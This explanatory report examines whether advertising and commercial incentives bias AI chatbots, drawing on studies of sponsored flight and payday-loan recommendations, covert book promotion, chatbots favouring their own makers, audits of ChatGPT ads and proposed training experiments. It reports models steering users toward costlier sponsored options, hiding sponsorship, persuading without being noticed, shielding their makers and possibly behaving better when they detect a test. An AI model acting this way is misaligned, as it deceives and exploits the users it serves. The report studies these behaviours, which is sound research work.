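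In the main test, a model working as an assistant on a flight booking site had to recommend to a user one of two economy flights from New York to Mumbai. The flights had similar times, but one cost $500 to $699, while the other, from a sponsoring airline, cost $1,200 to $1,500. The sponsor's flight typically cost more than twice as much, since the midpoints of the two ranges are about $600 and $1,350, although Wu and colleagues describe it as almost twice as expensive.

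In the standing instructions, the researchers asked the model to "prioritize displaying" flights from three sponsoring airlines, drawn at random for each trial. They did not tell it to recommend these airlines, and the basic version of the instructions did not mention a commission. Rewording the request in two ways made no significant difference. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

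### Seven kinds of conflict

Wu and colleagues derived seven conflicts of interest from American law on deceptive advertising and the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers are truthful, relevant and clear and give as much information as the listener needs. The table shows how often four of the models served the company in each conflict.

| What the model did | Claude 4.5 Opus | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
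|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 28% | 37% | 50% | 83% |
| Brought up a sponsored flight when the user had asked to book another | 56–69% | 66–93% | 93–94% | 100% |
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably | 0% | 3–34% | 18–43% | 93–97% |
| Left out that the flight was sponsored | 100% | 65–74% | 81–84% | 35–38% |
| Left out a price that made the sponsored flight look bad | 0% | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
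| Solved a maths problem but also promoted a paid study service | 25% | 39% | 0% | 47% |
| Suggested a sponsored payday lender to someone short of money | 0–1% | 60% or more | 71% | 60% or more |

The ranges in the four middle rows about flights cover poorer and richer users, with the models reasoning before they answered. The rates for descriptions, sponsorship and prices count only replies that brought up the sponsored flight. (Two figures are uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. Its text says Claude brought up the sponsored flight 28% to 50% of the time, and its introduction gives Gemini's rate for the study service as 31%.)

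A model's behaviour in one conflict of interest poorly predicts its behaviour in another. GPT-5.1 never promoted the study service, but it suggested the payday lender in most cases. Claude protected users the most overall, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never told them it was sponsored.

Two results are reassuring. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any model's replies. Every model also tried to solve the maths problem itself, so none withheld help to send the student to a sponsor.

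The models' behavior in the payday loan test is harder to excuse. The models were told to promote the lenders only "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". The users were short of rent, for example, or couldn't afford insulin for a younger brother. Payday lenders charge high rates and profit from borrowers who can't get out of debt, but every model in this test except Claude suggested them at least 60% of the time.

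### Reasoning and the user's apparent wealth

The researchers gave each model a detail about the customer, such as a job as a neurosurgeon or in fast food. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

The gap between richer and poorer customers widened when models reasoned before answering. They recommended the sponsored flight to richer customers 17.5 points more often than when they did not reason. The rate for poorer customers fell by 9 points, but the margin of error was 10.5 points, so it may not have changed. Reasoning is therefore not a general safeguard against commercial instructions.

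A model that recommends a $1,350 flight to a surgeon may do so only because her job suggests she can afford it. The comparison also mixes wealth with the reason for the trip. The richer customers wanted to go to a concert, see friends or take a holiday, while the poorer ones had to deal with a landlord or help a relative in trouble. Some of the difference could come from models handling urgent trips more carefully.

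A follow-up experiment separated these influences better by stating the customer's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the company's commission, from 1% to 20% of the ticket price. Wu and colleagues then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

chance of recommending the sponsored flight = *σ*(*α* + *β* × (cheap price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + *γ* × commission in dollars)

Here *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *α* is the model's starting preference, *β* measures how much it responds to the customer's extra cost, and *γ* measures how much it responds to the company's gain. The researchers rescaled the cost and the gain into standard deviations so that *β* and *γ* are comparable.

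For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, *β* was 0.81, *γ* was 0.35, and the starting preference was 33%. Raising the commission by one standard deviation would increase the chance of a sponsored recommendation from 33% to about 41%, while making the flight more affordable by one standard deviation would increase it to about 53%. For Gemini 3 Pro, *β* was 2.57 and *γ* was 0.01, so the size of the commission made almost no difference.

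Most models thus favoured the sponsors because the instructions named them, and the amount of money involved had less effect. A likely reason is that nobody had trained these models to earn commissions. A model trained with ad revenue as feedback might respond more strongly to the money.

### Whether the models were only following instructions

In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objected to the study, arguing that the best flight isn't always the cheapest and that a rich customer might gladly pay more for Emirates than for British Airways. But either airline could be the sponsor in a given trial, so a preference for better airlines can't explain why models kept choosing sponsored ones.

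Its other objection is stronger: the experiment may show only that models follow instructions, since the researchers told them to favour sponsors. Wu and colleagues also report no trials without a sponsor, which would have given a baseline. Without the instruction, a model would presumably have picked the expensive flight only rarely, since the flight had little else to recommend it.

Obedience doesn't fully explain the results, however, because Claude recommended the sponsored flight 28% of the time and Grok 83% under the same instructions. The result depended heavily on how each company had trained its model. In another test, the researchers added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models became more protective of the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, so a company can't count on a second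 instruction to cancel a commercial one.

But View from the Wing is right that none of this shows ChatGPT steering its users. The researchers themselves put the sponsors in the instructions.

### How people respond to a chatbot that promotes products

Wu and colleagues tested what models write but not whether it affects people's choices. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They believed they would receive the book they chose. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

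Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models. The last column below combines whether participants noticed any bias with how many of the books they then named as promoted actually were promoted. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
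| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The neutral chatbot is the closest of these to ChatGPT's design, because payment affected where a book appeared but not what the model wrote about it. Its users chose sponsored books slightly more often than chance, but not significantly more often than people using the search page. When the model promoted the books in its own words, users chose them more than twice as often. This is good evidence that separation is valuable, since most of the advertisers' gain came from what the model wrote.

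The persuasive models rarely made things up. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they were much more likely to attach caveats to the others. These caveats, and flat descriptions of rival books, predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored ones did, though this is a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. A chatbot could steer the student looking for a laptop in the same way without saying anything false, by mentioning one laptop's weak battery and another's dim screen while leaving out the third one's faults.

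The share of participants choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points when sponsored books were labelled. This fall was not statistically significant, although the data are also compatible with a fall of about 12 points. The researchers tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. The result is also weak evidence about the label on ChatGPT's ad card, because the experiment's label marked books that the chatbot itself was recommending, while the text above ChatGPT's card is supposed to be independent of the advertiser.

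Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in every condition, with no significant differences. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But few people may have cared much about their choice, since most gave up a book worth $7.40 on average for a dollar. People may be harder to persuade when they are spending $800 of their own money on a laptop. Participants who learned afterwards that a chatbot had been persuading them became about 5 percentage points less likely to keep the book, so getting caught would probably hurt a company somewhat.

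In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that put personalized ads into its replies, and compared hidden ads, labelled ads and no ads among 179 participants. In that study, 49% of users failed to detect ads woven into the text. According to an early version of the paper (2024), telling models to serve ads lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%, so a company's routine tests of ability could miss the change too.

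### Failed separation is not drift

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the commercial interest into the model's instructions or its text. That is direct influence, which OpenAI says it has ruled out. The experiments show what could happen if separation failed, but they are not evidence that it has failed in ChatGPT.

These tests do show that users can't be relied on to notice bias. In the bookshop experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people talking to an openly persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias. OpenAI might therefore receive few complaints if someone there added a sponsor to ChatGPT's instructions. The results apply more directly to Business Agents, where a model talks to customers under a seller's instructions.

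The experiments provide much less evidence about drift. Deleting the line about sponsoring airlines would remove the flight assistant's reason to favour them. If a model had drifted, its preference would be in its trained parameters and couldn't be removed this way. To find drift, researchers need to look for a tendency to serve the provider even when nobody has asked the model to.

### How models discuss their own makers' scandals

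Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for this kind of tendency. They collected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies, mostly from *The New York Times* and Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, with 25 types of question. For example, they asked the models to summarize a story, to say whether its author was fair, or to say whether it was a reason to boycott the company. None of the questions told the model to protect its maker.

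Other models then rated each reply from 1 to 5 by how favourably it treated the company. Simple averages would be misleading, because some companies' scandals are worse than others and some models are kinder to everyone. The researchers therefore used this equation, which they had registered in advance:

rating = average + model + story + judge + question type + *θ* × (own company or not) + error

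The first five terms allow for mild stories, models whose answers are generally lenient, generous judges and leading questions. *θ* measures how much more lenient a company's models are when the story is about that company. Suppose OpenAI's models score 0.3 points higher on OpenAI's scandals than on other companies' scandals. If other companies' models show the same difference, the OpenAI stories are milder and *θ* is zero.

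A *θ* of 1 would mean that a company's models were as favourable as possible to their maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else. The last column converts the estimates back to points on the five-point scale.

| Company | *θ* | 95% confidence interval | Points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
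| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

The effect is clear for the first four companies and absent for the other three. The effect for OpenAI is too small to notice in a single conversation. Measuring it took thousands of replies, which is one way this result resembles drift.

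Finke and Casper's tests are also relevant to revenue, at least indirectly. Given a story about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to sort out a billing problem, Claude Opus 4.7 advised the user to keep their subscription. GPT-5.5 told a user not to reduce their use of OpenAI over a report that one of its models had invented students' grades. Finke and Casper picked these replies because they were unusually favourable to the companies. In another case, Opus 4.7 refused to say whether to boycott Anthropic because it had "an obvious conflict of interest".

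However, the models' partiality did not track how much their companies depend on advertising. Meta and Google get most of their revenue from ads, and their models showed no effect. Anthropic has mocked the idea of ads in a chatbot, yet its models showed slightly more partiality than OpenAI's. Seven companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the results don't support the idea that selling ads makes a company's models favor it more.

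Partiality also does not seem to build up with each release. At all four companies, the newest model was the least partial, though the difference at OpenAI was negligible (0.032 for GPT-4o and 0.031 for GPT-5.5). The researchers warn that newer models may also be better at recognizing a test and behaving well in it.

### What else could explain the partiality

Finke and Casper consider three explanations. One is that a company may have trained its models to protect its reputation. They cite the document describing how Claude should behave, which includes being careful about reputational harm to Anthropic. But the passage they quote is about harm from Claude's own actions, so it is only weak evidence that Anthropic wanted Claude to defend the company in general.

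A second possibility is that the company caused the partiality by accident, for example by training on text from employees who think well of their employer. This explanation is the closest to drift, because an ordinary training decision would have served the company without anyone intending it. The third possibility is that the model can identify its maker and has come to treat that company's reputation as worth protecting, although nobody trained it to do so.

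Some of the effect could also come from models doubting that the stories were true. Many stories described events from after a model's training had ended. Anthropic's models showed signs of doubting 22% of the stories about Anthropic, compared with 9% of the others. Adjusting for each model's knowledge cutoff hardly changed the results, so unfamiliar news is not the main cause. But a model that has read a lot about the company that made it may still find an odd story about that company less believable.

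Preferences for particular news sources are another possible cause. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust* (Khan et al., 2026) found that models favor some sources over others, sometimes more than the content justifies, and that telling them not to doesn't remove the preference. If the worst stories about a company came mainly from outlets that its models happened to be biased against, the models would appear biased toward the company when they were actually responding to the source. The equation accounts for how all models treat a story on average, but not for one model's particular bias against the story's source.

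The equation also can't show which reply was right. It shows that xAI's models wrote more favorably about xAI than other models did, but if the others were too harsh, xAI's could be closer to the truth. That is unlikely to have happened by coincidence at four companies, but a study with expert readers could check.

*The Quiet Bundling* describes a similar preference in programming, where its commercial value is more obvious. When coding assistants could choose which company's AI service to build into a program, Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When told that the competitor's service was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. Companies charge for these services, so a model that favours its maker's service can bring in revenue without a sponsor. However, the cause could be familiarity, if each company's models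 have seen more examples of its own software.

### The missing experiment

These studies found models that favour their makers, but they can't show why. Comparing ChatGPT with an ad-free competitor wouldn't reveal the cause either, because the two models differ in their training text, their raters and much else. Researchers would need to compare copies of one model that differ only in whether revenue affected their training.

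They could start with a model that has learned from text but has not yet been through post-training, and make four kinds of copies:

| Copy | Reward during post-training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Benefit to the user | Provides the baseline |
| Placebo | The same, plus a small reward for a harmless trait such as British spelling | Shows how much any extra reward changes the answers |
| Engagement | The same, plus a small reward when the user returns the next day | Measures a pressure that subscriptions create as well |
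| Revenue | The same, plus a small reward when the user clicks an ad after the reply | Measures the pressure that ads add |

The revenue copies would never receive an ad as input. During training, separate software would show the user an ad after each reply, record whether they clicked, and pass only that result to the reward calculation. The researchers would then remove the ads and ask all the copies the same questions. Since none of the copies would have received an advertiser's message or bid, a consistent difference between the revenue copies and the others could only have come from the training.

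One copy of each kind wouldn't be enough, because training involves chance and even copies trained with identical rewards will differ a little. If the steering rate defined in the previous section had a standard deviation of one percentage point among identically trained copies, detecting a one-point effect of revenue with 80% probability would take about 16 copies of each kind (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 1² ≈ 15.7). Asking each copy more questions wouldn't solve this, since it would only measure the same few copies more precisely.

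The comparison should cover each way answers could drift. The researchers could count how often a copy turns a question about back pain toward mattresses, and how often it suggests a memory upgrade to someone asking about new laptops. They could ask each copy about the recalled battery and have experts judge whether the reply is complete, without knowing which copy wrote it. They could also repeat the flight test with commissions to see whether *γ* has grown. They should report results for easily persuaded users separately, because the simulated therapist trained by Williams and colleagues behaved badly only with the few users who rewarded it.

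A variation could test narrow neutrality. During training, laptop makers would pay the most per click for half of the revenue copies, and airlines would pay the most for the other half. The reward would be proportional to the payment. If the first group then recommended new laptops more often and the second recommended more flights, the bids would have changed the answers even though no bid appeared in any model's input.

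El and Zou came closest to this experiment when they trained models on the choices of simulated customers. But the models' task was to sell, and El and Zou compared them with untrained models rather than with copies trained for just as long on a neutral reward. Wu and colleagues influenced their models only through instructions. They mention rewards during training as a method others could try.

The results would depend heavily on how much weight the training reward gave to revenue. A model trained only on ad clicks would almost certainly learn to promote products, but we would learn little from that about a company that gave clicks a weight of 1%. The researchers should try several weights and report the smallest that changes the answers. If even a weight of 20% made no difference, that would be strong evidence against drift through post-training. A company could still steer users through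 suggested questions or product cards, which it can change without retraining the model.

A university group could run a small version of the experiment with an open model and simulated users, though simulated users may not click on the same things as real people. OpenAI and Google, which have data on real users' clicks and far more computing power, could run it with volunteers and publish the differences without revealing how they train their commercial models. Even then, a positive result would show that revenue can change a model's answers in this way, but not that it has changed ChatGPT's.

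## Tests of ChatGPT since ads began

Outsiders can test ChatGPT by opening accounts, asking it questions and recording the replies, though they can't retrain it. Since February 2026, academic researchers and marketing firms have done this hundreds of thousands of times, mostly to find out who gets ads, how often and from which companies. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with and without ads, which would be the most direct test of neutrality. Nobody seems to have published comparisons of free and paid accounts either, or of answers from before and after the ads began.

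### Who sees the ads

The first detailed academic study was *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published on 5 August. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they carried out a "sock puppet audit", in which researchers create fake accounts to see how a system treats different people. Their 91 accounts represented people from neighbourhoods that differed in income and racial makeup. In more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts, the accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about three ads per hundred conversations.

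Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. If the effect is constant, an account from a neighbourhood with a median income $50,000 higher would have about 64% lower odds (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The researchers found no significant effect of race, but warned that their sample was too small to settle that question. They couldn't explain the income effect, which might come from advertisers' targeting or from differences between the accounts' conversations. In October, three of them wrote an article for the Brookings Institution, apparently based on the same study, in which they discussed who sees the ads (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*).

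About 57% of the ads came from retailers and companies in the information sector. Most promoted a company, not a particular product. The researchers described the ads as "clearly separated from the LLM's response text", which supports OpenAI's claim that the ads look separate. Communicate Online reports what kinds of company advertised but not which questions their ads appeared beside, and it describes no test of whether the answers are independent of the ads.

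The income effect also complicates any test of the answers. Suppose ChatGPT uses people's locations and recommends cheaper laptops to those in poorer areas. Accounts that see more ads would then also get cheaper recommendations, even if the ads had no effect on the answers.

### How often ads appear beside commercial questions

Marketing firms have run larger tests, but they have a commercial interest in the subject. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports a count by SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking ads in ChatGPT. On 23 July, the company sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States, about 2,500 in each of 20 subject areas. Ads appeared with 25.94% of the answers, always as a single card below the answer.

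Two tests from earlier in the summer found ads less often. Evertune, an AI marketing company, ran more than 401,000 prompts between 21 May and 8 June and got ads with 1 in 8 responses (Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*). Floodlight, which sells advertising services, asked 550 questions about consumer products at about the same time and got ads with 16% of the answers, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Each company chose its own questions, so these figures don't show that ads became more common during the summer.

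SE Ranking also measured how well the ads fitted the questions. Its software turned each prompt and ad into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar each ad's list was to those of its real prompt and of random prompts. For 14.35% of the ads, the real prompt was no closer than a random one would typically be. A question about dating apps for serious relationships came with an ad for the clothing retailer Quince, and one about subscribing to a newspaper came with an ad for a Texas electricity company. The share of mismatched ads ranged from 2.6% for pets to 54.2% for news and politics.

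Mismatched ads give OpenAI no obvious reason to change the answers beside them, since a clothing company, for example, gains little from a slanted answer about dating apps. But Deda suggests that OpenAI may be placing ads in loosely related conversations because it doesn't have enough suitable conversations. If so, it could sell better-matched ads by leading more users toward shopping.

SE Ranking also found ads with 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% in an earlier test of Google's AI Mode. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rule against ads in conversations about personal health. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out that the prompts were commercial questions, that SE Ranking didn't publish the list of them, and that OpenAI ended its default block on ads beside medical advice in April. Under the current rules, for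 example, an ad could appear with a question about which dental insurance to buy.

A few companies dominated some subjects. The meal company Hungryroot placed about 80% of the food and drink ads, and Booking.com placed 63% of the travel ads. If dependence on advertisers leads to bias, as it seems to have done at the financial magazines, these subjects would be good places to look for favouritism. However, SE Ranking counted ads, not revenue, and different prompts could have produced different top advertisers.

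SE Ranking also bought ads in ChatGPT and got 1,263 clicks from more than 97,000 views, a rate of 1.3%. At $4 a click, that would earn OpenAI 5.2 cents per view, slightly less than the 6 cents it charged at launch. Few of the people who clicked then signed up for SE Ranking's service.

### Whether advertisers appear in the answers

SE Ranking came closest to testing narrow neutrality when it checked whether each advertiser also appeared in the answer above its ad. The answer named the advertiser in 4.44% of cases and cited its website in 3.63%. It linked to the exact page the ad promoted in only 12 of 12,974 cases. Deda advises companies not to expect ad spending to improve their place in ChatGPT's organic answers.

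These numbers show that buying an ad doesn't guarantee a mention, but they don't show whether it has any effect, because SE Ranking didn't measure how often the same companies appeared in answers when they weren't advertising. If that figure were also 4.44%, advertising would have made no difference. If it were 2%, the companies would have appeared more than twice as often when they advertised.

The overlap is even harder to interpret because OpenAI's ad system can use the model's reply to choose an ad. If an answer about hotels mentions Booking.com, the system may be more likely to choose a Booking.com ad. The answer would then have influenced the ad, but a tester who sorted answers by the ads below them could mistake this for bias toward advertisers.

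### What "ChatGPT Can't Sell" measured

Tannenbaum takes a more favourable view of ChatGPT in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (November 2026). He describes ChatGPT as aligned with buyers, meaning it helps them compare products and leaves them free to buy nothing. He thinks this is good for users but means businesses need a separate sales agent.

Tannenbaum's company, AISO Boost, is commercially associated with Javo, one such agent. If businesses believe that ChatGPT can't sell, they have more reason to buy Javo. Tannenbaum discloses the connection and cites another of his papers, which reports that Javo turned 21.6% more of the website visitors who talked to it into customers than a general-purpose model did.

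His main data are old conversations with GPT models. He selected 279 in which the user seemed to be asking for buying advice, then searched the first reply in each for certain phrases. A recommendation phrase such as "best option" appeared in 63 replies, and a qualification such as "it depends" in 109. None of the 279 replies contained a phrase that pushed the user toward a transaction, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". A stricter selection of 56 conversations also had none, but with so few conversations the true rate could be as high as 6.4%.

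These conversations took place between April 2023 and July 2025, before ChatGPT had either ads or Instant Checkout, so they can't show how advertising has affected it. Tannenbaum also examined newer answers from GPT-5.4 to 383 purchase-related prompts that his company had used to track brands for its customers. None of the answers to prompts asking for a recommendation contained a transaction phrase, but 9.52% of the answers to prompts using a word such as "buy" or "book" did. For Google's Gemini, the figures were 0% and 14.29%. Tannenbaum doesn't specify whether the GPT-5.4 answers came from the ChatGPT app.

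Tannenbaum searched both sets of data for phrases a salesperson would use to close a deal. A chatbot could recommend a new laptop and not mention a memory upgrade without using any of these phrases. If ChatGPT offered to compare mattresses for the man with back pain, Tannenbaum's method would at most count the offer as a "soft follow-up", a category that includes phrases such as "if you'd like". Such phrases appeared in 4.31% of the newer answers. He didn't check what ChatGPT was offering when it used them or whether they had become more common since ads began.

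Tannenbaum also ran a small experiment in which GPT-5-nano answered the same five shoppers once as a general assistant and once as a sales representative. It proposed a concrete next step to two of the five as an assistant and to all five as a sales representative. One customer thought their company might outgrow an office after six months, and the model recommended a 24-month contract when acting as a sales representative. Five cases are too few to establish an effect, and Tannenbaum says the test doesn't represent the deployed ChatGPT. Like the larger laboratory tests, it shows what can happen when a model is instructed to sell, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT has such an instruction.

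### An alleged change before the ads

Only one comparison over time seems to have been published, and it ends before the first ad appeared. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* covers 206,412 answers collected for 43 brands between 14 November 2025 and 22 January 2026. Around 1 December, the average number of sources cited per answer rose from 5.7 to 10.4. The brands' visibility in the answers rose from 41.3% in late November to 46.2% in December, then fell to 37.3% by the time OpenAI announced ads. Seer, a marketing agency that sells this kind of tracking, called the December change a "smoking gun" and concluded that OpenAI had been preparing for ads in secret.

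The data suggest that something changed, but there are better explanations than advertising. OpenAI regularly updates its models and search software, and it may have made ChatGPT cite more sources to help users check its answers. The timing also fits Seer's account badly, because Altman postponed work on advertising in early December, just as the change appeared.

Seer Interactive also reports that its data shifted toward commercial queries during the period. If the shift came from the agency's software submitting different questions, the answers would have changed even if ChatGPT hadn't. Seer emphasizes that 55.8% of brands (24 of 43) lost visibility, but coin tosses would produce at least that many losses about a quarter of the time. The average loss of 4.2 percentage points is stronger evidence of a change, but it doesn't show what caused it.

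Still, the agency has a large collection of answers from before the ads, which most researchers lack. Tannenbaum's company also holds hundreds of thousands of older conversations, but it doesn't release their text, partly for privacy reasons. Independent researchers could begin to measure how the answers have changed if either company let them repeat its old questions.

### What each comparison can reveal

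No single comparison can detect every kind of influence, so testers would need several.

| Comparison | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free accounts with ads on and off | Direct influence limited to accounts with ads | Misses anything that affects both groups |
| Free and paid accounts | Different treatment of paying users | Paid users may get different models and features |
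| A company before and after it starts advertising | Favouritism toward that company | Its other marketing may change at the same time |
| ChatGPT before and after February 2026 | Drift | Ordinary updates also change answers |
| ChatGPT and ad-free assistants over the same period | Drift, with changes common to all chatbots removed | OpenAI may have made unrelated changes of its own |

The first comparison is possible because free users can turn off ads in exchange for a lower message allowance, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reports. Testers could open 200 free accounts, turn off ads in a randomly chosen half, and ask all of them the same questions. They would need to confirm that both groups were using the same model. They should then compare all the answers from the two groups, whether or not an ad appeared with each one, because answers can influence which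 ads appear.

This test would be good at finding a commercial instruction that OpenAI gave the model only for accounts with ads. It would miss changes that affect every account, such as an instruction to favour a sponsor everywhere or a gradual shift caused by training for revenue. Suppose ChatGPT used to suggest a memory upgrade in 20% of its answers about slow laptops, and training for revenue reduced that to 12%. Both groups use the same model, so the rate would be 12% in each, and the test would find no difference.

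Testers could find such an instruction by working with an advertiser. A laptop maker could run ads only in randomly chosen weeks, while testers used separate accounts to ask ChatGPT about laptops. If ChatGPT recommended the company's laptops more often in weeks with ads than in weeks without them, advertising would be the likely cause. The random timing would avoid the doubts about causation that complicated the magazine studies. But a small advertiser might not get the favours that a large one would, and the test would miss any effect that took months to appear.

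OpenAI's gradual rollout of ads offered another chance to test whether they affect answers. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reported in February that only some eligible users were getting ads at first. If OpenAI chose those users at random, it could compare the answers they received with those everyone else received in the same weeks. Outsiders could have made the same comparison, but they would have had to infer which accounts were in the test from whether ads appeared.

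Outsiders can detect drift only by comparing ChatGPT's answers over time, and these comparisons can't easily identify the cause. If ChatGPT mentioned memory upgrades less often after February, OpenAI might have trained it to increase revenue, or memory might have become more expensive. Comparing ChatGPT with similar assistants without ads would help separate these explanations, since higher memory prices would affect their answers too. It would not rule out a change OpenAI made for reasons unrelated to money.

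### How many answers a test needs

Testers need many answers to tell a small effect from chance. For an 80% probability of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of answers needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is how often ChatGPT normally recommends the brand and *d* is the difference to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a laptop brand in 30% of relevant answers and the testers want to detect a rise to 32%. They need 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.02² = 8,400 answers in each group.

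| Rise from 30% | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| To 40% | 336 |
| To 35% | 1,344 |
| To 32% | 8,400 |
| To 31% | 33,600 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many answers. If SE Ranking asked its 2,500 prompts per subject once with ads on and once with ads off, it could detect a change of about 3.7 points. Marketing firms already collect enough answers for useful tests, but they haven't grouped them by whether ads were on or off.

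The formula assumes that the answers are independent. A hundred answers from one account are less informative than one answer from each of a hundred accounts, because location, past chats or an OpenAI experiment may affect every answer an account receives. With 100 answers per account, a correlation of 0.01 between answers from the same account roughly doubles the number of answers needed (1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99). The testers would need about 168 accounts in each group, with 100 answers from each.

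Researchers should also decide in advance which brands to test. SE Ranking found 1,159 advertisers, and testing each at the 5% level would make about 58 appear to gain or lose from advertising even if it had no effect. If two groups of 8,400 answers had identical observed rates, the true difference could still be as large as about 1.4 percentage points in either direction.

### Records that outsiders can't see

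Even a very large test can measure only what ChatGPT says, and not why OpenAI trained it to say it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that users can't check whether a model has been adjusted to favour certain products without access to its training data or fine-tuning. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could look for the following:

- The standing instructions for every version of ChatGPT, and logs of what the answering model received. These would show whether any ad, bid or sponsor's name had reached it, which would settle most questions about direct influence.
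- The reward signals used in post-training, with their weights and the guidelines for human raters. If ad clicks, purchases or predictions of either were among them, OpenAI would be training the model for revenue.
- The results of the A/B tests behind each release, including the versions OpenAI rejected. An auditor could check whether it had repeatedly chosen the more profitable version over one that gave better answers.
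- Changes to the rules for retrieving web pages, showing products and suggesting further questions, along with the reasons for them. OpenAI can use these rules to steer users without retraining the model.
- Contracts with retailers and other partners, which would show whether any of them had paid for better placement or received a promise of it.
- The targets and bonuses of the people who approve new models. A manager whose bonus depends on ad revenue has a reason to prefer a more commercial model even if ad clicks play no part in its training.
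- Saved copies of the models and search software from before September 2025, when OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, and from just before February 2026.

Written records may be incomplete, since staff sometimes raise concerns informally, as they did about flattery before the GPT-4o update. The saved models would therefore be especially valuable, because an auditor could ask old and new versions the same questions about slow laptops and back pain and give them the same saved web pages. If the newer versions suggested products more often, the training and release records could help show whether revenue was the reason.

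## Ad-free assistants and legal duties as alternatives

An audit can catch a company only after its chatbot's answers have drifted from neutrality. Other proposals are meant to remove the reason for that drift, either by having the company give up ads or by legally requiring it to put users first.

On 4 February 2026, five days before OpenAI began testing ads, Anthropic promised that its assistant, Claude, would stay ad-free. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users didn't ask for.

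### Anthropic's case against ads

Anthropic's main example is a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads would also consider whether the conversation "presents an opportunity to make a transaction". Anthropic concedes that helping the user and making a transaction often lead to the same answer, but its worry is the same as with the mattress offer to the man with back pain.

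Anthropic objects to ads even when they are kept separate from an assistant's answers. It argues that such ads would still reward a company for the time people spend with its assistant and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Developers also don't fully understand how the goals they set in training affect behaviour, so goals tied to ads could have effects nobody planned. Anthropic also expects ad incentives to grow once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

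The sleep example is the better argument, because return visits also matter to a company that sells subscriptions, as Anthropic does.

Under Anthropic's ad-free pledge, Claude can still help people find, compare and buy products. Anthropic wants it to handle whole purchases, as long as the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. Anthropic also accepts that ads people choose to see might avoid some of the problems. If Anthropic ever needs to "revisit this approach", it promises only to be transparent about its reasons.

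### Altman's reply about access

Anthropic promoted its decision with Super Bowl commercials. In one, a personal trainer who talks like a chatbot starts planning a young man's workouts, then plugs insoles with a discount code. Altman called the commercial "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI's most important ad principle forbids such plugs, according to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026). He had a point about the commercial, which showed direct influence, but his reply didn't address the part of Anthropic's written case that covers ads kept separate from the answers.

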